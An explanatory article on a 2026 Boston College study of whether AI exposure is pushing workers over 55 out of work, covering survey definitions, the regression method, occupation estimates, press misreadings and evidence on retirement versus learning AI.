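# Is AI pushing older workers out of their jobs early? The 2026 Boston College study and the evidence around it

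## The June 2026 report and the terms needed to read it

Older Americans whose jobs consist largely of work that artificial intelligence (AI) can do have become more likely to stop working since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher (2026) found this in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* by comparing the change among workers aged 55 and over in these jobs with the change among workers the same age in jobs where AI can do less. The clearest rise was in unemployment, while the share who had left work and called themselves retired hardly changed.

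Sanzenbacher is a professor of the practice of economics at Boston College and a research fellow at its Center for Retirement Research, which has studied retirement income since 1998. The center published his study in June 2026 as issue brief number 26-13. An issue brief is a short paper for policymakers and general readers. This one is seven pages long, including notes and references, plus an appendix with one statistical table. The center's Partnership Program supported the work, and the center thanks several financial firms for backing it, including Bank of America and Allianz Life, but the findings are Sanzenbacher's own. He writes cautiously that older workers in exposed jobs are "somewhat more likely" to leave work and that the pattern is worth watching.

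Much of the press coverage in July was about retirement. On July 13, InvestmentNews published *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (2026), although the article itself reported that the increase was particularly in moves into unemployment. Sanzenbacher told the business channel CNBC, "It's a statistically significant effect," meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference of that size. He added that the effect could be quite large for some occupations. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, repeated his remarks on July 17 in *Workers over 55 in AI-exposed jobs face new reality*, a story from the financial site TheStreet. On the same day, MarketWatch ran Sanzenbacher's own column, *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026). AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, also focused on retirement in *Is AI Causing More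 Early Retirements?*. By contrast, The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*, which drew on CNBC's coverage, mentioned unemployment rather than retirement directly below its headline. People who read only the headlines, including the one on Sanzenbacher's column, would probably have thought that workers were choosing to retire.

Until then, the public debate about AI and jobs had mostly concerned people at the start of their careers. In August 2025, a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson reported a relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Lichtenberg (2026) was still covering that debate in Fortune in June 2026. Sanzenbacher had also been thinking about AI mainly in terms of its effect on his students. In the MarketWatch column, he says that a Wall Street Journal headline, "The Workers Opting to Retire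 Instead of Taking On AI", and anecdotes of technology companies laying off older staff changed his mind.

The people in the Journal's headline chose to leave, while the laid-off staff had no choice. Sanzenbacher wanted to know whether national data showed signs of either kind of exit. He writes that he did not know what to expect and was not assuming a late-career "job apocalypse".

### Unemployed, out of the labor force, retired

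The brief's broadest measure is exit from work, which means that a person has a job at one interview and no job at another a year later, for any reason. Sanzenbacher then groups the people who exited by what they are doing instead. The categories come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey that the US government uses to calculate the official unemployment rate.

The survey covers about 60,000 eligible households a month. Interviewers ask people what they did last week and whether they have looked for work in the last four weeks, and a computer program uses the answers to assign each person a labor-force status. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. The assigned categories can differ a good deal from everyday usage.

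Take an invented worker, Carol, who is 58 and keeps the accounts of a furniture wholesaler. In February the wholesaler cuts her post. By March she has sent out her résumé and been to two interviews, and an interviewer from the survey who called that month would find her unemployed. She has no job, she could start one, and she has made at least one active effort to find one in the past four weeks. Whether she draws unemployment benefits makes no difference. The word "active" matters, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* excludes any kind of search that could not lead to a job offer without some further step. If Carol had only read job advertisements, or taken a course in new accounting software, she would not count as unemployed at all. (There is one exception to the search rule: people on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as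 unemployed even if they are not looking.)

By August Carol has had no offers and has stopped applying, though she still wants a job. The Bureau would now count her as out of the labor force, the category for everybody who neither has a job nor is looking for one, including students, full-time parents, people too ill to work and retirees. If she told the interviewer that she gave up because employers think she is too old, and she could still start a job if offered one, the Bureau would also give her the narrower label "discouraged worker". The official unemployment rate leaves out discouraged workers, so Carol's giving up would lower it slightly, although she is no better off than in March.

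In November an interviewer asks Carol whether she is retired, and she says yes. Nothing else in her life has changed since August. Retirement is the only one of these categories that depends on how people describe themselves. Since 1995 the survey data have divided people outside the labor force into retired, disabled and other, according to *EMPSTAT*, a guide from IPUMS CPS, the University of Minnesota database that Sanzenbacher used. Interviewers simply ask whether the person is retired, or still retired. The Congressional Research Service's *Retirement Trends in United States, 2000-2022* (2022) defines a retiree as someone aged 50 or older who identifies as retired and whose answers to further questions show that they are out of the labor force.

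Income does not affect whether the survey counts someone as retired. Carol counts as retired even though she cannot claim Social Security, the federal retirement benefit, until she turns 62, four years from now. Thompson (2025), in *The COVID Retirement Boom*, points out that not everyone claims benefits when they retire, and that there are no administrative records to check the survey's count of retired people against. Carol would count as employed again if a neighbor paid her for an hour of bookkeeping during the week the survey asks about.

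One lost job has taken Carol through three categories in nine months, and the date of the interview determines which one appears in the data. Sanzenbacher checks people's status once, a year after he first observes them in work. Someone who lost a job two months before that second interview may well still be searching, and could call herself retired a year later without this appearing in the brief. The tiny change in self-described retirement is good evidence that exposed workers were not going straight from a job into retirement in larger numbers, but much weaker evidence about where those who became unemployed end up.

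The unemployed include people who quit as well as people who were laid off. If Carol had resigned because she disliked the wholesaler's new software and had immediately started looking for another job, the Bureau would count her as unemployed and class her as a "job leaver". The brief gives a single figure for unemployment and does not separate people who quit from people who were laid off. Layoffs may be the more likely explanation for a rise in unemployment at 58, but that figure alone cannot establish it.

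### Exposure, adoption and percentages

AI exposure, the term behind much of the confusion about this study, is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Sanzenbacher took his exposure scores, which run from 0 to 100, from Digital Planet, a research initiative at Tufts University. Web and digital interface designers score 100, and workers who paint or spray for a living score 5. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* stresses in its methodology that the underlying measures concern how well AI can perform an occupation's tasks, not how easily it could replace the people who do them.

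An occupation can score high because software could take over the work or because software could make the people doing it much faster, so a high score is not a forecast of job losses. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* places many older workers in the second group, in managerial and professional jobs where AI adds to what experienced people can do if they learn to use it.

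AI adoption, unlike exposure, is the actual use of AI by workers or firms. The exposure score is assigned to an occupation, regardless of whether a particular office uses AI. If Carol's wholesaler had banned AI tools while an accountant at another firm used them all day, both women would have the same score in Sanzenbacher's data, and he has no information on which of them used AI.

The distinction between exposure and adoption matters here because the two follow different patterns by age. According to Sanzenbacher's calculations, workers near retirement hold jobs that are about as exposed as those of mid-career workers. But they use AI much less. AARP cites a study by scholars at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard in which fewer than 18 percent of workers aged 50 to 64 used AI at work, compared with more than 30 percent of those aged 30 to 49. An older worker can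 therefore have a highly exposed job without using AI, and she could still lose that job because her employer or a competitor uses it. The data show that people in exposed occupations leave work more often than before, relative to other workers, but inferring that AI made them leave requires other evidence.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10 percent to 12 percent is 2 percentage points. It is also a rise of 20 percent, because 2 is a fifth of 10. News reports on the brief favored the second kind of figure, especially an increase of "more than 25 percent" for computer programmers. That figure comes from a predicted rise from 8.7 to 11.1 percent in the share of older programmers who stop working within a year. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, or two to three more people leaving work in a year out of every hundred older programmers.

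### Three routes from AI to a shorter or longer career

Sanzenbacher uses the example of a news editor to explain why exposure could change the length of a career. An editor corrects spelling and grammar, verifies facts and figures, and judges whether an article is readable, and generative AI (the kind that produces text and images on request) can automate a good share of that work. The editor also has to come up with new stories and content that suit the audience, which AI may do less well. Sanzenbacher derives three possible outcomes from this mix of tasks, some of which AI could take over and some of which it could only support.

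One is replacement, where the publisher decides that it needs fewer editors because software can do the checking and correcting. Editors who lose their jobs either look for new ones, and so count as unemployed, or leave the labor force.

Workers may also leave to avoid the technology. Suppose the publisher wants to keep the editor but expects her to work with AI, which she would rather not learn. She may retire or look for a job that AI does not affect. Someone with three years of work ahead has less time to benefit from learning a new system than a colleague with thirty, so she may leave even if she is able to learn it. Sanzenbacher notes that some research found such departures when personal computers spread through offices.

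The remaining route leads to longer careers. If AI takes over the tedious checking, the editor can spend her day on ideas. She produces more, which may raise her pay, and she may enjoy the job more, so she has more reason to stay on. AI could also increase demand for editors even though it does part of their work. Sanzenbacher points to bank tellers as a precedent. Cash machines made tellers' routine tasks so cheap that banks opened more branches, and the new branches needed tellers for the work the machines could not do. Cheaper editing might likewise lead publishers to put out more and to want more editors. The editor benefits only if she takes up the technology, which is a serious condition given the gap in adoption between older and younger workers. Sanzenbacher also cites research suggesting that people who were comfortable with personal computers had longer careers.

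The survey's unemployed and retired categories correspond only roughly to replaced and reluctant workers, respectively. An editor who resigns to escape AI and is still looking for a safer job a year later is unemployed, as is a colleague whose job the publisher cut. If the editor who resigned has found a safer job by then, she is employed, and the brief does not count her as having left work, even though AI drove her out of her occupation. A replaced editor who has stopped looking for work may describe herself as retired, as Carol did.

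Replacement and avoidance raise the rate at which people leave work, while longer careers lower it, and the exit rate measures only the net effect. Sanzenbacher therefore asks which outcome "seems to be dominating so far". If AI is behind the rise he found, it has led more older workers in exposed jobs to leave than to stay longer. Some editors could still be working longer because of AI, in which case the measured rise would understate how many people it has pushed out.

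## How the Boston College study was done and what it found

### Two interviews, a year apart

The Current Population Survey, best known for its monthly figures, interviews the same households several times, so researchers can also use it to follow individual people. According to IPUMS CPS's *Linking and the CPS*, a household takes part for four months in a row, has eight months off, and then takes part for another four. A household that joined in October 2022 had its fourth interview in January 2023 and its eighth and last in January 2024.

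Sanzenbacher looked at people aged 55 and over who had a job at the fourth interview and checked whether they had one at the last, twelve months later. Someone who lost a job after the fourth interview but had another by the last counts as having stayed in work.

Following people this way depends on matching their records across interviews. IPUMS gives each person an identifier for this, plus a stricter version that also requires the same sex and race and a plausible change in age. Researchers cannot match everyone, because interviewers return to the same address rather than following people who move. IPUMS publishes weights to correct for the people who drop out, but Sanzenbacher does not say whether he used them. If older workers who lose their jobs often move somewhere cheaper or closer to family, his sample has too few of them.

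His fourth interviews run from January 2014 to April 2025, which puts the latest follow-up in April 2026, two months before the brief came out. He dropped everyone whose last interview would have fallen between March 2020 and December 2021, because COVID-19 affected whether they still had a job. The pandemic also disrupted the interviewing, and Thompson asks whether that distorted the count of retirees. He also dropped people whose fourth interview fell between December 2021 and November 2022, because ChatGPT launched during the year between their fourth and last interviews. Someone with a job in May 2022 and none in May 2023 may have stopped working before or after the launch, so they can't be clearly assigned to either group.

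| Fourth interview | Last interview | Place in the study |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to February 2019 | January 2015 to February 2020 | Before the launch |
| March 2019 to December 2020 | March 2020 to December 2021 | Left out: pandemic |
| January to November 2021 | January to November 2022 | Before the launch |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | December 2022 to November 2023 | Left out: launch falls mid-year |
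| December 2022 to April 2025 | December 2023 to April 2026 | After the launch |

Data for October 2025 are also missing. IPUMS CPS notes that the survey wasn't collected that month because of the federal government shutdown, so people whose fourth interview was in October 2024 have no follow-up.

That leaves 73 months of fourth interviews before ChatGPT's launch and 28 after it. Most of the "before" group dates from the long economic expansion that ended with the pandemic. Sanzenbacher treats the 28 later months as one block, so a worker employed in December 2022 counts the same as one employed in April 2025. His estimates are averages over those months and cannot show whether exits rose further as the technology improved and more firms adopted it.

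The sample contains 102,097 observations. Over the full period, 11.7 percent of workers with above-median exposure had stopped working a year later, compared with 14.1 percent of those below the median, so the results are based on roughly 13,000 exits from work.

### What goes into an exposure score

The exposure scores come from an index that Bhaskar Chakravorti, Christina Filipovic and Abidemi Adisa of Digital Planet published in March 2026. They combined three existing sets of occupation ratings, all of which use O*NET, a US database that breaks each occupation down into tasks, work activities and abilities.

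The most heavily weighted ratings come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who studied large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Human experts and the AI model GPT-4 each rated whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task. In both sets of ratings, the answer was yes for 14 percent of tasks. Digital Planet uses the average of the human and GPT-4 ratings.

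In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had looked at machine learning in general, applying a 21-point checklist to 2,069 work activities. An activity rates as suitable for machine learning if, for instance, it has well-defined inputs and outputs, nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the decision was made, and it requires no special dexterity. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from abilities instead of tasks. They used a crowd-sourced survey to judge which of 52 human abilities AI can imitate. It can imitate speech recognition, for example, but not explosive strength.

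Digital Planet merged the three measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix that captures as much of the variation among them as possible. The weights were 0.751 for the language-model ratings, 0.590 for machine learning and 0.296 for abilities, or about 46, 36 and 18 percent of the total. An occupation rated 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the three measures would have a combined score of 0.67, or 67 on the 0 to 100 scale.

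Many occupations lack at least one of the ratings. The language-model measure covers 91 percent of occupations, the machine-learning measure 70 percent and the abilities measure 67 percent. Where a rating is missing, Digital Planet spreads its weight over the others. If the imaginary occupation above had no machine-learning rating, it would score 72 instead of 67 for the same work. Two occupations a few points apart may therefore differ only in which ratings were available. More than half of the weight also comes from papers published in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

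Digital Planet also projects what share of jobs AI will eliminate in each occupation over the next two to five years. For computer programmers, the projection is 55 percent. Sanzenbacher did not use these projections because he needed a measure that leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

The last step was to match the scores to the people in the survey. Digital Planet uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Standard Occupational Classification, while the survey uses Census Bureau codes, which are often coarser. Loan officers and credit counselors, for example, have separate codes in the first system but share one in the second. In such cases Sanzenbacher averaged the scores, weighting them by the number of people in each occupation. He points out that this could make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is, because some workers with different exposure end up with the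 same score.

### The regression in plain terms

Older workers in exposed jobs leave work less often than other older workers, and did so long before ChatGPT. Their jobs are less physically demanding and pay better. Workers with above-median exposure earned $1,410 a week on average, compared with $869 for the rest, and 51 percent of them had a bachelor's degree, compared with 27 percent. Sanzenbacher therefore could not simply compare how often the two groups leave work. A comparison limited to the years since ChatGPT's launch might well have shown exposed workers staying on longer, which could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

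He therefore needed to estimate two things together, the gap that had always existed and the change in that gap after the launch. He used a probit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. In simplified form it is:

P(not working a year later) = Φ(a + b × score + c × score × after + controls)

The score is the worker's AI exposure. "After" is 0 if the worker's fourth interview came before ChatGPT's launch and 1 if it came later. For a computer programmer, whose score is 97, the term with c is zero in 2017 and c × 97 in 2023. The number b measures how exits varied with exposure before the launch, and c measures how that relationship changed afterward. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve is flatter near the ends, so the same increase in the input raises the probability of leaving less for someone who was already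 very unlikely to leave.

The regression controls for race, marriage, number of children, education, part-time work, public-sector employment, weekly earnings, whether the worker's industry is a physical one such as construction or manufacturing, and whether the worker's spouse has retired. It also has a separate term for each year of age, so the estimate for exposure does not pick up differences in age. Sanzenbacher ran the same regression for four outcomes: not working at all, being unemployed, being out of the labor force and calling oneself retired.

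The appendix table lists "month-specific fixed effects" among its controls. These are probably seasonal, with one term for all Januaries, one for all Februaries and so on. The table also estimates the effect of another control, the return on the Nasdaq stock index over the following year. Everyone whose fourth interview fell in a given month, such as May 2017, has the same Nasdaq return, so a regression with a separate term for every month of the sample could not estimate that effect. The table shows no term for a general shift in exits after the launch.

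If the regression really has no separate term for the period after the launch, it would partly attribute a rise in exits across every kind of job after 2022 to AI exposure. The after-launch score jumps from zero to 54 for the average worker, so it can reflect almost anything else that changed at the same time. The stock-market control would account for some of these changes, but probably not all. Adding the missing term would resolve the problem and would be a small change.

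### The eight estimates

Sanzenbacher reports his results for an 18-point increase in exposure from the average score of 54. That increase is one standard deviation, a common measure of how spread out the scores are. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that pass his test for statistical significance.

| Status at the last interview | Gap before the launch | Change after the launch |
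|---|---|---|
| Not working | -0.55* | +0.50* |
| Unemployed | -0.03 | +0.28* |
| Out of the labor force | -0.54* | +0.28 |
| Retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT launched, older workers with an exposure score of 72 were less likely to stop working within a year than those with a score of 54 who were similar in every other respect the regression accounts for. The estimated difference was about five or six people per 1,000. After the launch, it was less than one per 1,000.

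The rows for unemployment and for leaving the labor force should add up to the row for not working. After the launch, they add up to 0.56 instead of 0.50 because the S-shaped curve gives slightly different effects in each regression.

An estimate passes the test if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 10 percent of the time when there was no real difference. The changes in not working and in unemployment also pass the stricter 5 percent limit that researchers often use. The change in people leaving the labor force does not meet the 10 percent limit, and the change in retirement is far from meeting it.

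In the table, Sanzenbacher estimates equally large increases in transitions from exposed jobs to unemployment and out of the labor force, but he cannot rule out chance as the explanation for the second. Readers could easily take his statement that exposed jobs saw increases in transitions to unemployment "but not out of the labor force" to mean that the second increase did not happen.

The appendix shows why one estimate is statistically significant and the other is not. It gives the average effect of one point of exposure, along with a standard error, which measures how far an estimate might be off because of chance in sampling. The change is 0.00012 for unemployment, with a standard error of 0.00005, and 0.00017 for leaving the labor force, with a standard error of 0.00012. For 18 points of exposure, these changes come to about 0.22 and 0.31 percentage points. By these figures, the rise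 in people out of the labor force is larger but much less precisely estimated. Unemployment is uncommon among older workers, and a small change is easier to detect in something uncommon than in something common.

Two standard errors either side of each estimate, again for 18 points of exposure, give a rough range of plausible effects. For unemployment, the range runs from just above zero to a rise of 0.4 points. For leaving the labor force, it runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.7, and for retirement, from a fall of nearly 0.4 to a rise of about 0.4. So although the retirement estimate of 0.02 points gives no sign that more exposed workers were retiring at a higher rate, the study could have missed an increase as large as the one it estimated for unemployment.

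"Unemployment, not retirement" is a fair description of the best estimates, but "not retirement" does not mean "still in the labor force". If the group outside the labor force grew by 0.28 points and the retired group by only 0.02, nearly all the growth would have come from people who did not call themselves retired. The overall increase is not statistically significant, so this is only a possibility to investigate further.

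The survey has some of the detail that such a follow-up would need. IPUMS CPS breaks down what people outside the labor force do if they are neither retired nor disabled, and its *UH_RETWANT_B1* describes an item that records whether retired people aged 50 and over want a job. Sanzenbacher reports neither, though the item on retired people would be especially useful because it could help separate people who are glad to have stopped working from people who would go back if somebody hired them.

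In the years before the launch, exposed workers were less likely to stop working but no less likely to call themselves retired; the estimate for retirement is slightly positive, though not significant. They were instead less likely to leave the labor force in other ways, which would make sense if the main benefit of a desk job is that fewer people have to give up work because of their health. The advantage in "career longevity" that Sanzenbacher attributes to exposed jobs was therefore not later retirement in the survey's sense of the word.

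For most older workers, circumstances at home still matter far more to whether they leave than how much of their job a chatbot could do. Having a retired spouse is associated with a 4.6-point higher chance of stopping work within a year, while an 18-point difference in AI exposure added half a point after the launch. Working part time, another of the study's controls, is associated with a 4.4-point higher chance.

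### From estimates to occupations

Because standard deviations are hard for most readers to interpret, Sanzenbacher also calculated what the regression implies for six occupations. These are the figures the press reported. For each occupation, he used its workers' average characteristics and average economic conditions to estimate the chance of stopping work within a year, with and without the after-launch effect of exposure.

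| Occupation | Before the launch | After the launch | Extra exits per 1,000 workers | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 2 | about 2% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 6 | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 11 | 9% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 17 | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22 | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 24 | 28% |

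Out of 1,000 older accountants and auditors, 99 would have stopped working within a year under the old pattern and 121 under the new one. The relative increase for programmers looks so large partly because so few of them used to leave. The same 24 extra exits per 1,000 would raise the rate for painters by 18 percent, compared with 28 percent for programmers.

These percentages are estimates, not observed exit rates. Sanzenbacher estimated one relationship between exposure and exits from all 102,097 observations, then calculated what it implies for a job with a programmer's score. In the appendix, the after-launch change is 0.029 percentage points for each point of exposure. Multiplying that by the programmers' score of 97 gives 2.8 points, and the flatter part of the curve reduces this to the published 2.4. The chart could look much the same even if older programmers had become less likely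 to leave work since 2022, provided people in other exposed jobs had become more likely to.

Likewise, the regression predicts a change in proportion to the score, so the tiny increase for painters, at the other end, is not evidence that their careers were stable after 2022. For a job with a score of zero, it would predict no change whatever the workers did.

Painters are also a slightly unfortunate example because the score used for them isn't the score for house painters. In his MarketWatch column, Sanzenbacher contrasts web designers with a "house painter" and later gives painters a score of 5. In Digital Planet's ranking, that score belongs to people who set up and run coating, painting and spraying machines, mostly in factories. House painters are not among the twenty lowest-scoring occupations, and the highest score in that group is 20. A house painter with a score of 20 would have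 a predicted increase of about 6 extra exits per 1,000 instead of 2. This doesn't change the main result, but the comparison that most news stories used is a little less stark than it looks.

The brief gives no margins of error for the occupation figures, but they all come from the same estimate, so its standard error can be used to work out a rough range. Two standard errors either way puts the increase for programmers between about 3 and 45 extra exits per 1,000. If the regression is set up properly, it is reasonably safe to conclude that exits increased, but "more than 25 percent" is much more precise than the data allow.

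Even with the predicted increases, the exposed jobs still have lower exit rates. Programmers remain the least likely of the six groups to stop working, and accountants are still less likely to stop than maintenance workers or home health aides. The gap between programmers and painters shrinks from 48 exits per 1,000 to 26. The finding that the exposed workers' advantage has nearly vanished comes from comparing people with the same pay, education and type of industry, while programmers and painters differ in all three.

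Sanzenbacher attributes the remaining gap to higher educational requirements, lighter physical work and better pay. His appendix supports the roles of physical work and pay more clearly than that of education. Workers with twice the weekly earnings were about 1.7 percentage points less likely to stop working, while those in physical industries were 1.8 points more likely to stop. Once the regression accounts for earnings, a college degree makes almost no difference to the overall exit rate, and graduates were slightly more likely to be unemployed a year later.

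### What the headlines made of it

The reports in July mostly gave the right numbers but described them wrongly. AARP wrote that workers aged 55 and over had been more likely to "quit or retire" in jobs that AI can do. The data do not show who quit, and retirement is the outcome that barely changed. AARP also wrote that older programmers were as much as 25 percent more likely to "leave the workforce". But that prediction includes people who are still looking for work.

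The Star-Telegram story, by contrast, described the departures as "far more like involuntary displacement than voluntary early retirement". That may turn out to be true, but the unemployment figure also includes people who quit. The story also presented the predictions as measured changes, saying that programmers "saw" their exit rates increase and painters "recorded" a rise of 2 percent. It said exits among accountants climbed "above 22%", which could make readers think that more than a fifth of older accountants now stop working each year, but the predicted rate is 12.1 percent.

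The Next Web came closer to the study's findings by writing about unemployment rather than retirement. It also called the effects modest in absolute terms and noted that AI-exposed jobs were still the safer ones. But it left out the equally large estimate for people leaving the labor force, which is the main reason to be careful about contrasting unemployment with retirement. InvestmentNews used a headline about retirement but said the study does not prove AI caused the departures, which is also Sanzenbacher's position.

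Some of the confusion comes from Sanzenbacher himself. The brief's regression equation labels the outcome "Probability of retiring", but that describes only one of the four outcomes, and he found almost nothing for that one. The headline on his column was also about retirement. He told AARP that people "just get out of town" because they do not want to learn the technology, but his data contain no information on why anybody left.

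He does have a reason to talk about retirement. His earlier research with Alicia Munnell and Matthew Rutledge, which he cites in an endnote, found that losing a job involuntarily often leads to early retirement. Some of the people he counts as unemployed may since have retired, but the Current Population Survey cannot show whether they did, because he found them out of work in their household's last interview.

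## The view that older workers are retiring rather than learning AI

People who think AI is bringing retirement forward usually picture someone like a 61-year-old who is good at her job and has a few years left before she retires. Her employer tells everyone to start using AI. Nobody threatens to dismiss her, but she decides she would rather leave now. The case that such workers exist is stronger than you would expect from the retirement figures in Sanzenbacher's brief, and it starts with a calculation about time.

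### What a new tool is worth near the end of a career

Learning a tool takes time at the start and saves time afterward, for as long as the person goes on working. Someone close to retirement pays the same cost as a younger colleague but has fewer years in which to recover it. In its simplest form:

net gain = (hours saved per year × years left at work) − hours needed to learn

Suppose an accountant needs 100 hours of practice with an AI tool, which then saves her an hour a week, or 48 hours over a working year. If she has 2 years left before retirement, she saves 96 hours, four fewer than she put in. A colleague with 15 years left saves 720 hours, a net gain of 620. Economists usually give later benefits less weight than immediate ones. With a discount of 3 percent a year, the colleague's gain shrinks to about 470 hours and the accountant's loss grows to 8, so learning the tool is still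 worthwhile only for the colleague.

Alexander Bick, an economic policy adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made the same point to AARP about someone six months from retirement: "Is it worth it to learn that technology?" He thinks this calculation explains why older workers use AI less, and he rejects the idea that they are less skilled or less willing to learn. Sanzenbacher gave AARP a similar explanation for his remark that some people leave to avoid learning AI.

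The result depends heavily on how long the tool takes to learn and how long the skill stays useful. The table shows the undiscounted net gain in hours under three sets of assumptions.

| Time needed to learn | 2 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, once | -4 | +620 |
| 20 hours, once | +76 | +700 |
| 100 hours, and again every three years | -4 | +220 |

Chatbots respond to ordinary English, so 20 hours may be enough to learn to use them for drafting letters or looking things up, and in that case learning would be worthwhile even for the accountant. Rebuilding a month-end routine around AI could take far more than 100 hours. The last row covers tools that change quickly. If a skill becomes outdated after three years, nobody gets more than three years of savings from learning it once, so a worker with four years left has as much reason to start today as one with fifteen.

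Age is also a poor guide to how much longer someone will work. A 55-year-old who plans to stop at 67 has twelve years left, and nearly half of workers in a Transamerica survey cited by AARP expect to work past 65 or don't plan to retire. Under the assumptions in the top row, learning pays for itself after 25 months. Among the older workers with above-median exposure in Sanzenbacher's sample, 11.7 percent had stopped working a year later. At that rate, about 22 percent would stop within two years, before learning had paid for itself, and the rest would have a good reason to learn.

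A bigger gap in the argument is that the accountant could avoid learning AI without retiring, if her employer let her carry on as before. Retiring would cost her two years' pay. The more exposed workers in Sanzenbacher's sample earned $1,410 a week on average, or about $147,000 over two years. At that pay and a 40-hour week, 100 hours of her time is worth about $3,500, and she might well do the learning during paid hours. Few people would give up $147,000 to avoid spending $3,500 worth of their time.

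Those who might retire rather than learn AI already found another two years of work barely worthwhile, perhaps because they have enough saved and are tired of the job. A fairly small annoyance can be enough to make them leave. If the payback argument is right, AI should therefore bring some retirements forward by months more often than by years, mainly among people who were about to leave anyway and whose employers insist that they use it.

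### People who left because of AI

Jennifer Kerns, the main subject of Rogelberg's Fortune article *More tech workers are retiring early* (2026), fits that description closely. She retired in March 2026 at 60, after more than 30 years in the technology industry, most recently as a program manager at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. She was already planning to retire. Nearly all the managers above her had left over a couple of years, and her youngest child was about to become too old for the family's health insurance. Then AI became the company's "sole focus", which she told Fortune "was really it for me."

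But Kerns did not make the accountant's calculation. She says she could learn to use AI and was not afraid of losing her job to it. She thinks AI is a bubble and dislikes what it may do to the arts. "It offends me," she said. Someone who objects to a technology, or thinks it useless, has no reason to learn it at 35 either, but at 60 she can afford to act on the objection.

In April, The Wall Street Journal published an article on workers retiring instead of taking on AI. One of its reporters, Lauren Weber, later discussed a 68-year-old from her reporting in *One way to avoid AI altogether?* (2026), an episode of Marketplace's public-radio technology program. He had started as a graphic designer and become a content strategist for a hospital system. He had already been through desktop publishing and the move to the web, and he did not want to go through another such change. He was using AI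 to learn Spanish but objected to learning AI for an employer.

The formula counts only hours, so it leaves out the burden of his weariness. Steve McConnell, a retirement planner whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks such weariness is especially common in technology, where people have had to adapt to personal computers, the internet, mobile devices, cloud computing and now AI within about 30 years. Each time, they must decide whether to join in again. Jasmine Escalera, a career expert at the résumé company Zety, told 10News that experienced professionals may be asking, "is it really worth it for me to learn a whole new technology?"

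AI may have ended the content strategist's career sooner than he would have liked. But at 68, he had already worked past the age at which most Americans stop, which Rogelberg puts at 62 to 64.

Other workers in these stories left because their employer offered them a buyout. In April 2026 Microsoft made its first voluntary buyout offer, to certain US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Steve Otteson, a 55-year-old software engineer with almost three decades at the company, expected to work for a few more years until Microsoft offered him nine months' pay to quit, according to The Seattle Times' *Older tech workers are tapping out early. Here’s what that looks like* (2026). Kevin Estes, a financial adviser in Seattle, told Fortune that he regards these buyouts as a way to cut costs by shedding people on high salaries. Workers who accept such offers leave voluntarily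 and may well call themselves retired, but it would be a mistake to count them as refusing to learn AI, because the company initiated their departure.

These accounts show that some people leave partly because of AI, but not how many, because reporters sought out such people. Marketplace reports that about 37 percent of Americans aged 55 and over are in the labor force, down from around 40 percent a decade ago. That decade includes the pandemic, as Marketplace notes. The figure also has no upper age limit, so it falls as the large baby-boom generation moves through its seventies, even if people of each age work as much as before.

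Retiring early was also common long before AI. Rogelberg cites an Allianz Life study in which 42 percent of Americans retired earlier than they had intended. When AARP asked 1,337 retirees in May and June 2026 for their main reason for retiring, 21 percent named illness or disability and another 21 percent said they had enough money. Sixteen percent cited becoming eligible for Social Security, and 15 percent cited pension benefits. Many of these people must have retired well before ChatGPT existed, so the survey cannot measure AI's effect on retirement since then. It does suggest that people who retire partly because they dislike new software usually have a stronger reason too, as Kerns did. In the same survey, 39 percent of people aged 50 and over who were working or looking for work said their main reason was to pay for basic living expenses, so they are unlikely to retire just to avoid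 learning AI.

### Do older workers avoid AI?

Workers over 50 use AI less than their younger colleagues do, which fits the payback argument. The figures for the younger groups in the study that Bick co-wrote fit it less well. Nearly 30 percent of those aged 18 to 29 used AI at work, a smaller share than among those aged 30 to 49. If working years left mattered most, the youngest group should be well ahead. Their jobs probably give them fewer uses for AI, and differences between jobs could explain part of the gap at older ages too.

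AARP has surveyed people aged 50 and over in the labor force about AI every year since 2024. Its March 2026 survey of 1,015 people is the most recent evidence on their attitudes.

| Workers aged 50 and over | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work to a great or some extent | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Have had AI training at work | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Are interested in such training | 48% | 47% | 49% |
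| See AI only as a threat to their line of work | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| See it only as an opportunity | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| See it as both | 30% | 31% | 37% |

With about 1,000 people in each survey, the rise in AI use between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be sampling error. The fall in the share who see AI only as a threat is less certain. People who retire to avoid AI also drop out of the survey, which makes the remaining workers look friendlier to AI, but this can explain only a little of the change. Even if two of every hundred workers had quit over AI, and all of them had seen it only as a threat, the share with that view would have fallen from 29 percent to just under 28.

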